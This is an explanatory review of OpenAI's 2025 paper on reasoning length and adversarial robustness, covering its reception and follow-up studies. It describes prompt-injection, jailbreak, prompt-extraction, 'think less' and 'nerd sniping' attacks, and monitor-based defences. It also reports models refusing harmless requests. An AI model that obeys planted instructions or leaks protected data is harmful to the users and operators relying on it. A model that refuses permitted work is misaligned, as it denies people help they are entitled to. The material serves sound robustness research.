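# Reception and follow-up of OpenAI's 2025 paper on inference-time compute and adversarial robustness

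## What the January 2025 paper tested and found

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning chain, before its final answer. Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer one request, as distinct from the far larger amount used to train it. A longer reasoning chain takes more inference-time compute. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) reported that two of OpenAI's reasoning models withstood many kinds of attack better when they reasoned for longer, and that in many of the tests the attacks almost stopped working.

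The paper has eleven authors. The first three, Wojciech Zaremba, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and Boaz Barak, contributed equally. The sixth, Yaodong Yu, is now an assistant professor of computer science whose research focus, according to the University of Maryland's page *Yaodong Yu*, is trustworthy machine learning. OpenAI published a plain-language summary, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), on 22 January, and the full paper appeared under the same title on the preprint server arXiv on 31 January.

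Adversarial robustness is how reliably a model behaves as intended when someone crafts its input to make it fail. The input may be a jailbreak, which a user writes to make the model break its own safety rules, or a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and is intended to override what the user asked for. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of model responses in which the attacker gets the intended result.

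### Why the claim was notable

Image classifiers that beat people on standard tests still misread pictures after changes too small to see. Zaremba and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said the field of adversarial robustness "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

The best defence available was adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for a model $f$ whose average error $L$ is low over inputs $x$ with correct outputs $y$. Adversarial training looks for a model whose error stays low even after an opponent has altered each input in the most damaging way:

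$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{t \in T} L(f(t(x)), y)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the set of alterations that leave the correct output unchanged. The developer has to know $T$ beforehand, but nobody can list every way to disguise a forbidden request. In practice, developers train against the attacks they know while attackers look for others, which Zaremba and colleagues compare to whack-a-mole. The method is also expensive, and interventions of this sort often make a model worse at ordinary tasks.

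Larger models had not solved the problem either. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) correlated chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with the computation used to pretrain them, pretraining being the long first phase of training on general text. The correlations for jailbreak resistance were slightly negative: −15.2% for jailbreaks written by people, and −22.5% and −9.2% for two automated methods. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, so these figures are poor evidence that more pretraining reduces resistance, and they don't suggest that it helps.

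In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found similarly mixed results when they attacked models of very different sizes that had received no safety training. On a task of classifying film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Given results like these, a defence that needed no advance knowledge of the attack and also improved ordinary performance would be new.

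### How the experiments worked

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024. They requested several levels of reasoning effort and recorded how often the attacker succeeded at each. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and, apart from the image tests, used no special defensive prompts. The models already had OpenAI's standard safety training, which matters for the tests on harmful requests but hardly at all for the arithmetic.

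Most of the results have two dimensions, how much the defending model reasons and how much effort the attacker makes. Depending on the attack, effort is measured by the length of the hostile text, the number of tries or the number of planted instructions. This is a better design than a single success rate, since a defence can look strong merely because the attacker made little effort. Howe and colleagues found that attack success climbed smoothly as they gave the attacker more computation.

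Some attacks were static, or fixed in advance, while others were adaptive, meaning the attacker revised them in response to the model. Human testers carried out some of the adaptive attacks, and an automated attacker built from a language model carried out others. The third kind was a white-box attack, which used the model's internal parameters to optimise the hostile input directly.

### Arithmetic with a hostile passage

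The cleanest test uses school arithmetic. The prompt tells the model to ignore everything inside a marked span, then presents the span, then asks a question such as 66 times 53 (3,498). The attacker controls everything in the span but cannot write the marker that closes it. The attacker picks one of three wrong answers to aim for: 42 whatever the question, the correct answer plus one (3,499), or seven times the correct answer (24,486). The attack succeeds only if the model gives the chosen wrong answer, so an ordinary multiplication error does not count.

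The researchers tested each of these three goals on three kinds of problem: addition, multiplication and competition-style questions from the MATH dataset. In the static version of the attack, known as many-shot, the attacker fills the span with a long series of worked examples that all follow the wrong rule, hoping the model will continue the pattern. The attack succeeded more often when it used more examples. But for any fixed number of examples, success fell towards zero as the model reasoned more, and this held for every combination of problem and goal.

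Zaremba and colleagues print one reasoning chain in which the span held 22 examples ending in 42. The model brings up following the pattern, returns to the instruction to disregard the span, and then calculates 3,498. This fits the obvious guess that longer reasoning helps because it leaves room to check the instructions again before answering, but a single transcript does not establish that this is the reason in general.

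The decline was not always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then succeeded less often as it increased further. Zaremba and colleagues believe that the model at first lacks the computation to solve the problem and multiply the result. With somewhat more reasoning it can do what the attacker wants, and with more still it rejects the instruction. If so, the low initial success rate reflects weak arithmetic rather than robustness, and a small increase in reasoning can make a model easier to attack when the attacker's goal takes some work.

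### Instructions hidden in web pages

The researchers also tested a browsing task, a less artificial setting than arithmetic with a labelled hostile span. They built it from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that were hard for GPT-4 to answer from memory but easy to answer with a web search. The model received a question and a web page that contained the answer. The researchers had inserted instructions into the page to output a fixed code word instead, and they varied the number of insertions. More reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings.

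A second version gave the model a sequence of browsing results with the hostile text in the last one. The attack's success rate again approached zero once the amount of reasoning passed a certain threshold. Raising the number of insertions from 1 to 256 hardly helped the attacker here. The authors suggest this may be because other messages came between the hostile page and the final answer.

The result is encouraging for software agents that browse on a user's behalf, but the attack was fairly easy to recognise. The researchers added instructions to the page without changing its existing content, and the order to print a code word was unrelated to the user's question. A page that supplies a plausible false answer would pose a different problem.

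### Known jailbreaks and harmful requests

For harmful requests, the researchers used the StrongREJECT benchmark. Souly, Lu and colleagues built it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) because they thought many published jailbreaks were much less effective than their inventors claimed. It consists of forbidden questions that call for specific harmful information and an automated grader that scores how much useful information a response gives.

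OpenAI's version had 35 jailbreaks, taken from social media and research papers, and 60 questions that violated the company's internal content policies. For each question, the researchers applied every jailbreak, kept the worst 10% of the responses and averaged their scores. They then averaged the results over all the questions. This strict scoring corresponds to an attacker who knows which few jailbreaks work best on each question. By that measure, robustness rose almost without interruption as the models reasoned more.

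The results were very different when the researchers used other attacks on the same forbidden questions, a task they call Misuse Prompts. The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to ask how people had done such things in the past, the success rate reached 25% in some cases, and more reasoning did not reduce it. The automated attacker, which could rephrase requests freely, succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

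Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policy. Much of the information requested has both harmful and innocent uses. Once the rewording removes the harmful intent, the policy may well permit an answer, but the grader still compares that answer with the original, harmful question and counts a success for the attacker. In the authors' example, a question about getting away with plagiarism was reworded in the past tense, and the model gave a general account of how plagiarists had escaped detection. The grader marked this as assistance with wrongdoing, though the authors saw nothing illegal in it.

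The explanation is plausible, and the printed samples support it. But it was proposed after the fact, based on a closer look at responses, and a handful of samples is too few to tell how many of the counted successes were harmless. The simpler explanation, that the rewording worked and more reasoning did not help the model detect it, may be right for some of them.

The researchers separate ambiguous tasks from unambiguous ones. On an ambiguous task, informed people can disagree about whether a response breaks the rules, and human evaluators of the misuse prompts often had trouble agreeing. The arithmetic and browsing tasks are unambiguous because the wrong number or the code word either appears or does not. Human evaluators and the automated grader agreed every time on the browsing task. The researchers placed an internal test of compliance with a clear-cut subset of OpenAI's rules for its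 models between these extremes, but counted it among the unambiguous tasks on which reasoning helped.

Most of the unambiguous tasks are also artificial, and "Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness" describes its results on more realistic tasks as mixed. The steep curves for arithmetic are therefore weaker evidence of how a deployed chatbot would fare than they appear.

### Four conditions for robustness

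Zaremba and colleagues name four things that have to be in place before a model can respond safely under attack:

1. The model can separate the parts of its input, so that it can tell data from instructions and higher-ranking instructions from lower-ranking ones.
2. A specification exists: rules that set out what the model should do, what it should refuse and which instructions take priority.
3. The model knows the specification, because the text is in its input or because training taught it the rules.
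4. The model can apply the specification to a particular case, including cases unlike anything in its training.

"Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness" says that it addresses only the ability to apply the rules to a case, and that it does not fully solve even that problem. It uses the analogy of a legal system, in which legislators and constitutions supply the law and judges apply it. In this analogy, the experiments test whether a judge decides better with more time to think when the law is clear.

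These conditions help explain the results. In the arithmetic task, the researchers put markers around the hostile text and stated a one-line rule in the prompt. The model mainly had to apply that rule, and more reasoning helped it do so. The rules for the misuse prompts left room for argument, and longer reasoning cannot settle a question that the rules leave open. A model that reasons carefully about a loophole may correctly conclude that the request falls inside it.

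### Too little reasoning, and too much

If reasoning protects a model, an attacker has a motive to interfere with the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues describe two ways this could happen, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of the field, file both under "reasoning length attacks". (The same survey wrongly credits the OpenAI paper with experiments on open-source models. All the models it tested were OpenAI's own.)

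In a "think less" attack, the hostile text gets the model to cut its reasoning short. The researchers combined a prompt they had found through human testing with 64 many-shot examples. This attack was clearly more effective than the ordinary many-shot attack on o1-mini, whose reasoning became much shorter, but it had much less effect on o1-preview. They note that a defender can detect the attack by flagging responses with suspiciously little reasoning. They also checked whether their other attacks had been shortening the model's reasoning unnoticed. Most had not, since the amount of reasoning stayed about the same under attack and in some cases grew.

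Much newer evidence confirms how vulnerable a model is without any reasoning. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied "decision models", which pick an action from a list in a fraction of a second without writing a reasoning chain. One of these, OpenAI's Luna Decisions, has the same base model as the reasoning model GPT-6 Luna. Li and colleagues gave both models 48 small tasks on synthetic web pages, each in two misleading versions where a comment made a false claim. They told the models to weigh such comments against the page's own records. Luna Decisions answered 38.54% of the misleading pages correctly, compared with 95.83% for GPT-6 Luna at low effort, which used fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning on average. The mean response time was 0.29 seconds for Luna Decisions and 1.94 seconds for GPT-6 Luna.

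The two products may differ in more than their reasoning. A fairer comparison uses only GPT-6 Luna, where the attack success rate fell from 19.79% with no reasoning to 4.17% with low reasoning. The sample is small, but these pages contained plausible falsehoods of a kind the 2025 browsing test left out, and the model needed only a very short reasoning chain to catch most of them.

The opposite failure is "nerd sniping", after the slang for distracting a clever person with an irresistible puzzle. A model sometimes reasons far longer than a task of that difficulty usually takes, and the paper describes the extra text as unproductive loops. At every requested level of effort except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often among the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than among those with a typical amount. Requesting more reasoning still helps on average, but an unusually long chain of reasoning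 in a particular response is a bad sign.

The length may not have caused the failures, since an attack that confuses the model could plausibly produce both a long chain and a wrong answer. Zaremba and colleagues present nerd sniping as a possible strategy for attackers. They built no dedicated attack to test it, although their automated attacker found this kind of distraction in some runs. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) went further in *OverThink*, planting decoy problems in the material that reasoning models read. On one set of reading questions, the models produced up to 46 times as much reasoning as before and still gave correct answers. The attack made the models slower and more expensive to run, which suggests that a long chain does not in itself cause wrong answers and that much depends on its content.

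OpenAI acknowledges on its summary page that it had imperfect control over how much the models reasoned. The researchers used the simplest method, asking for more reasoning, and did not train the models to use it well. OpenAI calls such training a promising direction for further work.

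## How Boaz Barak and outside commentators read the result

On its summary page, OpenAI called the result "a promising sign" and listed the main exceptions. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on OpenAI's alignment team, has since discussed adversarial robustness several times in blog posts, comments and a course. Most of these statements concern robustness in general and do not mention the paper, so they are better evidence of how much work Barak thinks remains than of his view of this experiment. Yaodong Yu appears to have made no public comment on the paper.

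### Barak's view before and just after the paper

The earliest statement is a comment about a training method called deliberative alignment, which Barak posted on the forum LessWrong before the paper came out. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes teaching a model the text of its safety specification and training it to reason about that text when it answers. Barak wrote that o1 was already more robust than o1-preview and that this trend should continue as models became more capable. Barak argued that a model that can reason about a rule can apply it to cases unlike its training examples, such as a request in another language.

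Barak's claim is close to the paper's thesis but not the same. He compared two successive models, which may differ in many ways, while the paper compared each model with itself at several levels of reasoning.

On 24 January 2025, two days after OpenAI announced the paper, Barak published *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* on the blog Windows on Theory. Its tone is much less hopeful than the paper's. Barak wants AI systems to follow a specification even when adversaries supply part of the input. For high-stakes uses, Barak writes, developers should be able to reach any number of "nines" of reliability, "possibly by dedicating resources to safety that scale with the required level". This goal is roughly the paper's idea, but Barak adds that nobody knows how to achieve it today.

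The post uses commercial aviation, which has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, as its yardstick. The paper's test with human attackers gives some sense of how far o1-preview was from that standard. Zaremba and colleagues had forty testers attack the model without knowing how much reasoning it was using. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a violation at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, with no steady trend across the three levels in between. Doubling the attacker's work is useful, but a model that fails about once in 23 expert attempts has only one nine of reliability.

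*Six Thoughts* also ranks detection above prevention. Barak quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that an alarm protects a house from burglars better than a lock does. An attacker needs to get past a refusal only once but has to avoid detection on every query. Barak also notes that many questions have both good and bad uses, and that a model often cannot tell from the question which one the person intends. The OpenAI paper's misuse prompts posed this problem, and longer reasoning did not help with them. A monitor that can check who is asking and what else they have asked has more evidence of their intent.

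Barak says that detection still requires robustness, because attackers can target the monitoring models too. He adds that safety may need more inference-time compute for monitoring than for generating answers. In the LessWrong discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, one reader objected that the argument dealt only with people misusing a public service, which the reader considered a tiny part of the risk from powerful AI. Barak replied that he had deliberately chosen an example that already exists, and that some detection would always be necessary if even a small fraction of AI systems were misaligned.

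In comments from 2026, Barak says an operator can use the extra computation to run several copies of the monitor with different prompts, and so be surer that a model has done nothing bad. He argues that this works because current models do not collude with each other. He may be right about collusion, but a hostile input could still fool every copy at once, because copies of one model probably share many weaknesses.

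### The "buffer overflow of the 2020's"

Barak taught a course on AI safety at Harvard in autumn 2025. According to lecture notes by Ege Cakar, a student, Barak was "personally worried" that prompt injection would be "the buffer overflow of the 2020's".

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for input. If the program does not check the input's length, an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker may be able to make the computer run the spilled data as instructions. Programmers have known about this since the 1970s, but for a long time they patched one program after another before accepting that they needed a more fundamental solution, such as programming languages that prevent the error by design.

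Prompt injection is similar in that a stranger's data ends up working as a command. The comparison also implies that patches won't be enough and that developers have to design systems with the problem in mind. Cakar's notes describe one such design, from a guest lecture by Nicholas Carlini, the security researcher whose remark about 9,000 papers the OpenAI paper quotes. In this design, one model reads untrusted documents but has no permission to act on them, while another has that permission but never sees the documents. Longer reasoning may make a model better at spotting a planted instruction, but it doesn't stop the instruction from reaching a model that can act on it.

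OpenAI has since been fairly open about the problem of prompt injection. Nolan reported in December 2025 that the company expects some of these attacks to persist (*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

The same class heard about a small experiment by three students, Ely Hahami, Emira Ibrahimović and Lavik Jain, that took its prompt format from the OpenAI paper. They told a model to ignore a marked span and answer a factual or mathematical question, then used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to find hostile text that would make it answer 42. On one question about an Argentine minister, the model gave 42 with low reasoning and the right answer with high reasoning. But over the whole experiment, more reasoning reduced the attack success rate less than the students had hoped and less than the paper suggested. Cakar gives no success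 rates and does not name the model, so this is only a hint that the paper's curves may not carry over to optimised attacks.

### Whether Barak's statements fit together

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, published on Windows on Theory in March 2026, Barak writes that as models become more capable, they also become more aligned, including in how well they follow their specification. But Barak considers the improvement too slow for the rising stakes, and still lists adversarial robustness among the problems nobody has fully solved.

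I think the statements are mostly consistent.

The comment on o1 is about whether robustness is improving, while the later posts are about how much robustness serious uses require. Robustness can improve every year and still fall well short of that level. The buffer overflow comparison, which points towards redesigning systems, is in some tension with the 2026 post, which calls for ways to turn more computation into better alignment and denies that one clever idea is missing. *Six Thoughts* leaves room for both, since it calls for several layers of defence. Barak does not say how much of the protection should come from better models and how much from restrictions around them.

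### Willison's reading and the press

The software developer Simon Willison wrote about the paper on 22 January 2025, the day OpenAI announced it, calling it "a really interesting paper" with "a huge caveat". Language models receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. Willison regards this as the root of prompt injection, and the paper does not offer a solution to it. The researchers acknowledge that their work does not address some conditions for robustness, including separating the parts of the input.

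The browsing test shows that a model can often resist planted instructions without any such separation. Willison's objection still holds because an attacker can keep trying new inputs, and a success rate near zero on one set of attacks does not mean the next attack will fail. In August 2025 he quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

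Willison also regretted that the paper gave no concrete examples of "think less" and "nerd sniping". The researchers had little to print for nerd sniping, since they had mainly noticed a pattern in their results. His complaint is stronger for "think less", because they had a working prompt and outsiders needed it to repeat the test.

Press coverage added little. VentureBeat described the experiments in some detail and reported the exceptions, but quoted no outside expert. It also said that attackers were "actively exploiting" inference time, although the attacks were the researchers' own. The Decoder put the new weaknesses in its headline, *"Nerd sniping" and "think less" attacks emerge*, and the general improvement in its opening paragraph.

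### Wei and Carlini on whether language models are easier to defend

In *Paradigms and Robustness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Alex Wei (2024) explained why reasoning might help. Wei worked at OpenAI and had joined the o1 team, so this is an insider's argument for the approach. Wei gave the talk in October 2024, three months before the paper, and was not responding to its result.

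Wei traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train chat models. First, a model learns several objectives, such as continuing text fluently, following instructions and staying safe, and an attacker can set them against each other. Second, safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model may decode a request in an unusual encoding but fail to refuse it. With room to reason, a model can decode a request, follow it and judge its safety one step at a time, instead of doing all three at once. Even simply having the model draft an answer and then check it for safety stops most of the jailbreaks Wei had seen.

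Wei also said that more reasoning would not fix every attack, citing ambiguous policies and questions about how people did things in the past. Those are the cases where the OpenAI paper later found no benefit. The paper's explanation for that failure came after the results, so Wei's earlier description of the problem gives it some support, although Wei was a colleague and hardly an independent observer.

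Carlini, who works at Anthropic, spoke in Barak's course about language models in general, not the paper. In Cakar's paraphrase, a student asked whether robustness would be as hard for language models as it had been for image classifiers, and Carlini answered that it was still a really hard problem but looked more tractable. He said that attackers usually have no direct access to a language model's gradients, which show how to change an input to get a desired output, and that researchers had set up the older image problem in a way that favoured the attacker.

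Two things weaken the point about gradients. It does not apply to models whose parameters anyone can download, and Carlini said in the same lecture that attacks built on one model worked on others 20 to 80 percent of the time. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a position paper from February 2025, argues that language models have made the field's problems harder. Researchers working with images could define a small change to a picture and measure accuracy on a test set, but with language models they often cannot say exactly what counts as a successful attack. Both views can be right, since a defence may work better in practice while researchers find it harder to show that it works.

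Carlini also compared standards across fields, half in jest. Cryptographers call a system secure if breaking it takes about 2^128 attempts. An ordinary computer system counts as secure at 2^32 and broken at 2^20. In machine learning, the standard for security is 2^1, the odds of a coin toss. OpenAI's testers needed 22.6 attempts, or about 2^4.5.

### The charge of safetywashing

*Safetywashing* uses its title word to mean presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety. More reasoning makes a model better at nearly everything, so this is an obvious criticism to make of the OpenAI paper. Zaremba and colleagues raise it themselves and concede that it could apply to their work. They reply that their datasets are not inherently correlated with capability, and that *Safetywashing* found negative correlations for similar ones. They add that an operator can increase reasoning when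 the stakes are high.

The claim about correlations holds for jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues scored 26 chat models on general capability, using twelve standard benchmarks, and compared the results with the models' safety scores. More capable models tended to resist jailbreaks slightly less well. The correlation was −31.4% for jailbreaks written by people, and −42.8% and −28.4% for two automated methods.

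One of the image datasets in OpenAI's tests was ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. *Safetywashing* reports a 97.9% correlation between accuracy on ImageNet-A and accuracy on ordinary images, so an improvement on ImageNet-A is almost certainly an improvement in general image recognition.

Ren and colleagues did not test the arithmetic and browsing tasks, so there is no evidence either way for them. This is a serious gap because those tasks produced the OpenAI paper's clearest results. The tasks depend heavily on following an instruction correctly, which may well be a general skill. MT-Bench, a benchmark of helpfulness in conversation, had a 78.7% correlation with capability.

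Another problem with the reply is that the correlations in *Safetywashing* compare different models, most of which differ in how much pretraining they received. They cannot show whether robustness and capability rise together when one model reasons for longer, as the OpenAI paper argues they do. The negative correlations do support the narrower point that inference-time compute helps where pretraining had not.

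The evidence is against the charge that the safety gain is not real, at least on the unambiguous tasks, where attacks failed more often. *Safetywashing* even counts it in a technique's favour if it ties robustness to scale, because researchers can then work on problems that scale will not fix. But OpenAI's paper does not show a gain in safety *relative to* capability, so that charge stands. A model that reasons better may also give more dangerous help to an attacker who does get through, which the experiments did not measure.

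Barak's position differs from the paper's reply. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* says that safety and alignment are capabilities. In a comment, Barak gave the example that designing a chemical weapon at least half the time is a capability, and so is obeying, at least 99.999% of the time, an instruction never to design one. On this view, it is not a problem that reasoning improves both, but a developer has to measure them separately. *Safetywashing* recommends that new safety evaluations report their correlation with capability. Zaremba and colleagues did not do this for their new tasks, though they could have plotted attack success against an ordinary benchmark score at each level of reasoning.

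## Repeating the test on open models, with reasoning hidden and visible

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, criticized OpenAI's paper for giving little detail on how the researchers had increased the computation. Zaremba and colleagues write in the OpenAI paper's abstract that they did so by "simply allowing the models to spend more compute on reasoning", which is too vague for anyone else to repeat. Wu, Xiang and colleagues also objected that OpenAI had tested only proprietary models, so nobody knew whether smaller models with public parameters would benefit.

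Wu and colleagues repeated the test on open models, using a published method to control the length of the reasoning chain. They also asked what happens when the attacker can read the chain, which OpenAI hides.

### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced the method, which they call budget forcing. It edits the reasoning chain while the model is writing it:

1. The researcher sets a budget, say 1,000 tokens.
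2. If the chain reaches the budget, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning and the words "Final Answer:", so the model has to answer at once.
3. If the model tries to stop earlier, the software suppresses the end marker and writes "Wait" instead, and the model goes on reasoning.

Muennighoff and colleagues suppressed the end marker to make a model double-check its work. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 50% to 57%, then levelled off. They warn that doing this too often can send a model into repetitive loops, so a budget of 16,000 tokens does not guarantee 16,000 tokens of useful reasoning.

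Wu and colleagues applied budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens to 12 models from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Phi families, including two with extra safety training. They give the range of sizes as 7 to 32 billion parameters, though the smallest model on their list has 8 billion. They used three benchmarks:

- **Prompt injection:** 500 examples from SEP, in which a passage of text contains an unrelated question that the model should ignore. The model fails if it answers the question.
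- **Prompt extraction:** 570 examples from Tensor Trust, in which a user tries to make the model reveal confidential text from its own prompt. The model fails if it gives away the exact passcode.
- **Harmful requests:** 450 requests from SORRY-Bench in 45 categories, with another language model judging whether the tested model refused.

They report robustness, the share of cases in which the model withstood the attack, so higher numbers are better.

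### Results when only the final answer counts

To represent hidden reasoning, Wu and colleagues scored only the final answer. On prompt injection, the robustness of QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, rose from about 35% with a budget of 100 tokens to about 75% with 16,000. On prompt extraction, which OpenAI had not tested, it rose from about 60% to 80%. Most of the other models improved too. On harmful requests, robustness barely changed, and Qwen3-8B stayed at around 70% at every budget.

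This matches OpenAI's results, with gains on clear-cut tasks and little or none on harmful requests. Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that harmful requests are ambiguous. But their prompts for injection and extraction also included rules telling the model to ignore instructions in the data or to keep secrets, while the harmful requests had no added rules. A longer reasoning chain gives a model more chances to consult a written rule, so the missing rule could explain the flat curves as well as ambiguity does. Testing harmful requests with the policy in the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

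The benefit against prompt injection does not extend to every model and attack. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning made Qwen-Flash easier to hijack in nearly all the agent tasks tested. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated injected goals but not at noticing them. OpenAI's arithmetic test showed a mild version of this effect, in which a little more reasoning helped the model compute the attacker's wrong answer.

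### Short reasoning or interrupted reasoning?

A budget of 100 tokens is about one short paragraph. When a model would naturally write more, budget forcing cuts it off, perhaps before it reaches the rule it is supposed to apply. The low scores at the left of the curves may therefore be due to interrupted reasoning rather than short reasoning, and some of the later rise may just be due to larger budgets cutting off less of it.

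Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, used a better design for this question, setting the budgets relative to the models' natural reasoning length. They gave three models, two of which Wu and colleagues also tested, a user's personal details and asked whether to share a particular detail in a given situation. With no set budget, the models reasoned for 350 tokens on average. Green and colleagues then forced them to use half, one, two and three times that length. The final answers leaked less with each increase, including those beyond the natural length, and the privacy score rose by 9.85 percentage points in total. So recovery from interruption does not fully explain the improvement, at least on this task.

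But the models also became less willing to share details they should have shared. As the budget rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens, this measure of usefulness fell by 7.8 points for one model and 3.5 for another. Green and colleagues suspect that each inserted "Wait" prompts the model to reconsider, which makes it more cautious about everything. If they are right, budget forcing gives the model a cue to reconsider as well as more computation. The injection score in Wu and colleagues' test would not show this loss of usefulness, because a model passes if it ignores the planted question, even if it does the main task badly.

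*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open models by cutting their reasoning to fractions of its natural length and by forcing it to continue past its natural end. The tests used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, and 2,885 harmless prompts that an overcautious model might refuse. Once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision, so cutting the reasoning off after that point makes little difference. Forcing the models to reason for longer also had little effect.

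Within the natural length, more reasoning tended to make three of the models comply more with both harmful and harmless requests. The fourth, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, complied with fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly moves a model along the trade-off between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. They could also predict the final decision fairly well from the model's internal state at the first token of reasoning, which suggests that the outcome is largely settled before much of the apparent deliberation.

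Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) found a stronger effect in the same direction. They capped the reasoning of three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output). On StrongREJECT, the attack success rate fell almost steadily as the cap dropped from 1,024 tokens to single digits, and was lowest with reasoning off. On a set of disguised requests, the rate stayed high until the cap was close to zero. The shortest caps produced the best results, the opposite of what should happen if interruption by itself made models unsafe.

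Wu and colleagues infer from the flat curves that extra reasoning at least adds no risk on harmful requests when the reasoning chain is hidden. That may hold for their models on SORRY-Bench, but Chen and colleagues tested one of the same models on other requests and found it did worse with more reasoning.

More reasoning has helped models respond safely to requests whose harm is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful meaning a model has to piece together from a long text. The share of safe responses, apparently from gpt-oss-20b, rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. The model has to work out what is being asked before it can know to refuse, so it makes sense that more effort helped. The test also used the model's own effort settings, which avoids the problem of interruption. Yet *Strong but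 Brittle* (2025) found that the same settings hardly changed how well gpt-oss models resisted jailbreaks aimed at the reasoning itself.

The content of a model's reasoning probably matters more than its length. *RAPO* (2026) split reasoning chains into sentences and counted those concerned with safety. These sentences made up a larger share of the chain when the model refused than when a jailbreak succeeded, and the share shrank as the attacks became more complex. This is only a correlation, and a model that is about to refuse will naturally write more about safety.

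### Results when the reasoning counts too

Wu and colleagues then scored the reasoning chain, counting a failure if forbidden material appeared anywhere in it, whatever the final answer was. The curves now pointed downwards. On prompt injection, R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% robust at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. Its robustness to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%, and on harmful requests the models lost 20% to 40%. Wu and colleagues call this an inverse scaling law. (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), from the same month, uses the term for something else, a loss of accuracy on certain tasks as models reason longer.)

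They explain the result with a short argument from probability. Suppose that at every token there is at least some small chance $p$ that the model writes something forbidden, given that it has not done so already. The chance of getting through one token safely is then at most $1-p$, and the chance of getting through $L$ tokens is at most $(1-p)^L$. So the chance of at least one failure is

$$\Pr[\text{failure within } L \text{ tokens}] \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

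With $p = 0.0001$, this risk is about 1% for a chain of 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000.

The formula depends on $p$ never falling to zero. A model that has decided to refuse and spends the rest of its budget repeating that decision may add almost no risk per token, so the curve would level off well below 100%. The preprint calls the law "intuitively motivated", while the abstract in the NeurIPS listing for *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* calls it "theoretically motivated". The preprint's wording is more accurate, because the argument does not show that real models have a minimum risk per token.

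The direction of the result follows without any assumption about $p$. A chain of 1,000 tokens contains its own first 100, so any forbidden text in the short version is also in the long one. A measure that counts a single bad token anywhere as a failure can only stay level or get worse as the chain grows, apart from random variation between runs. The downward slope therefore follows from the scoring method and cannot show that models reason less safely as they go on. The scoring method does not determine the size of the drop, so the experiment's main contribution is to show that the drop is not negligible.

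How much the drop matters depends on the attacker, as Wu and colleagues point out. Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change what the model finally says or does. That attacker gains nothing if the answer to the planted question appears only in the reasoning chain. The largest drop, from 90% to below 20%, therefore concerns the case where visible reasoning matters least. But someone trying to extract a password succeeds as soon as it appears on the screen, and someone seeking dangerous instructions can copy them from the chain even if the model then refuses.

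Studies of confidential data partly avoid the scoring problem because they can compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on could raise or lower the total amount leaked. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models invented personal records, such as those of a hospital portal, and told them never to reveal one person's data to another. Qwen3-8B leaked protected data in 42% of its answers with reasoning on, down from 55% with it off. But with reasoning on, 65% of replies contained protected data in either the answer or the reasoning, so anyone who could read both saw more leaks than with reasoning off. Across the four model families that can reason, 3% to 49% of complete replies leaked data in the reasoning but not the answer.

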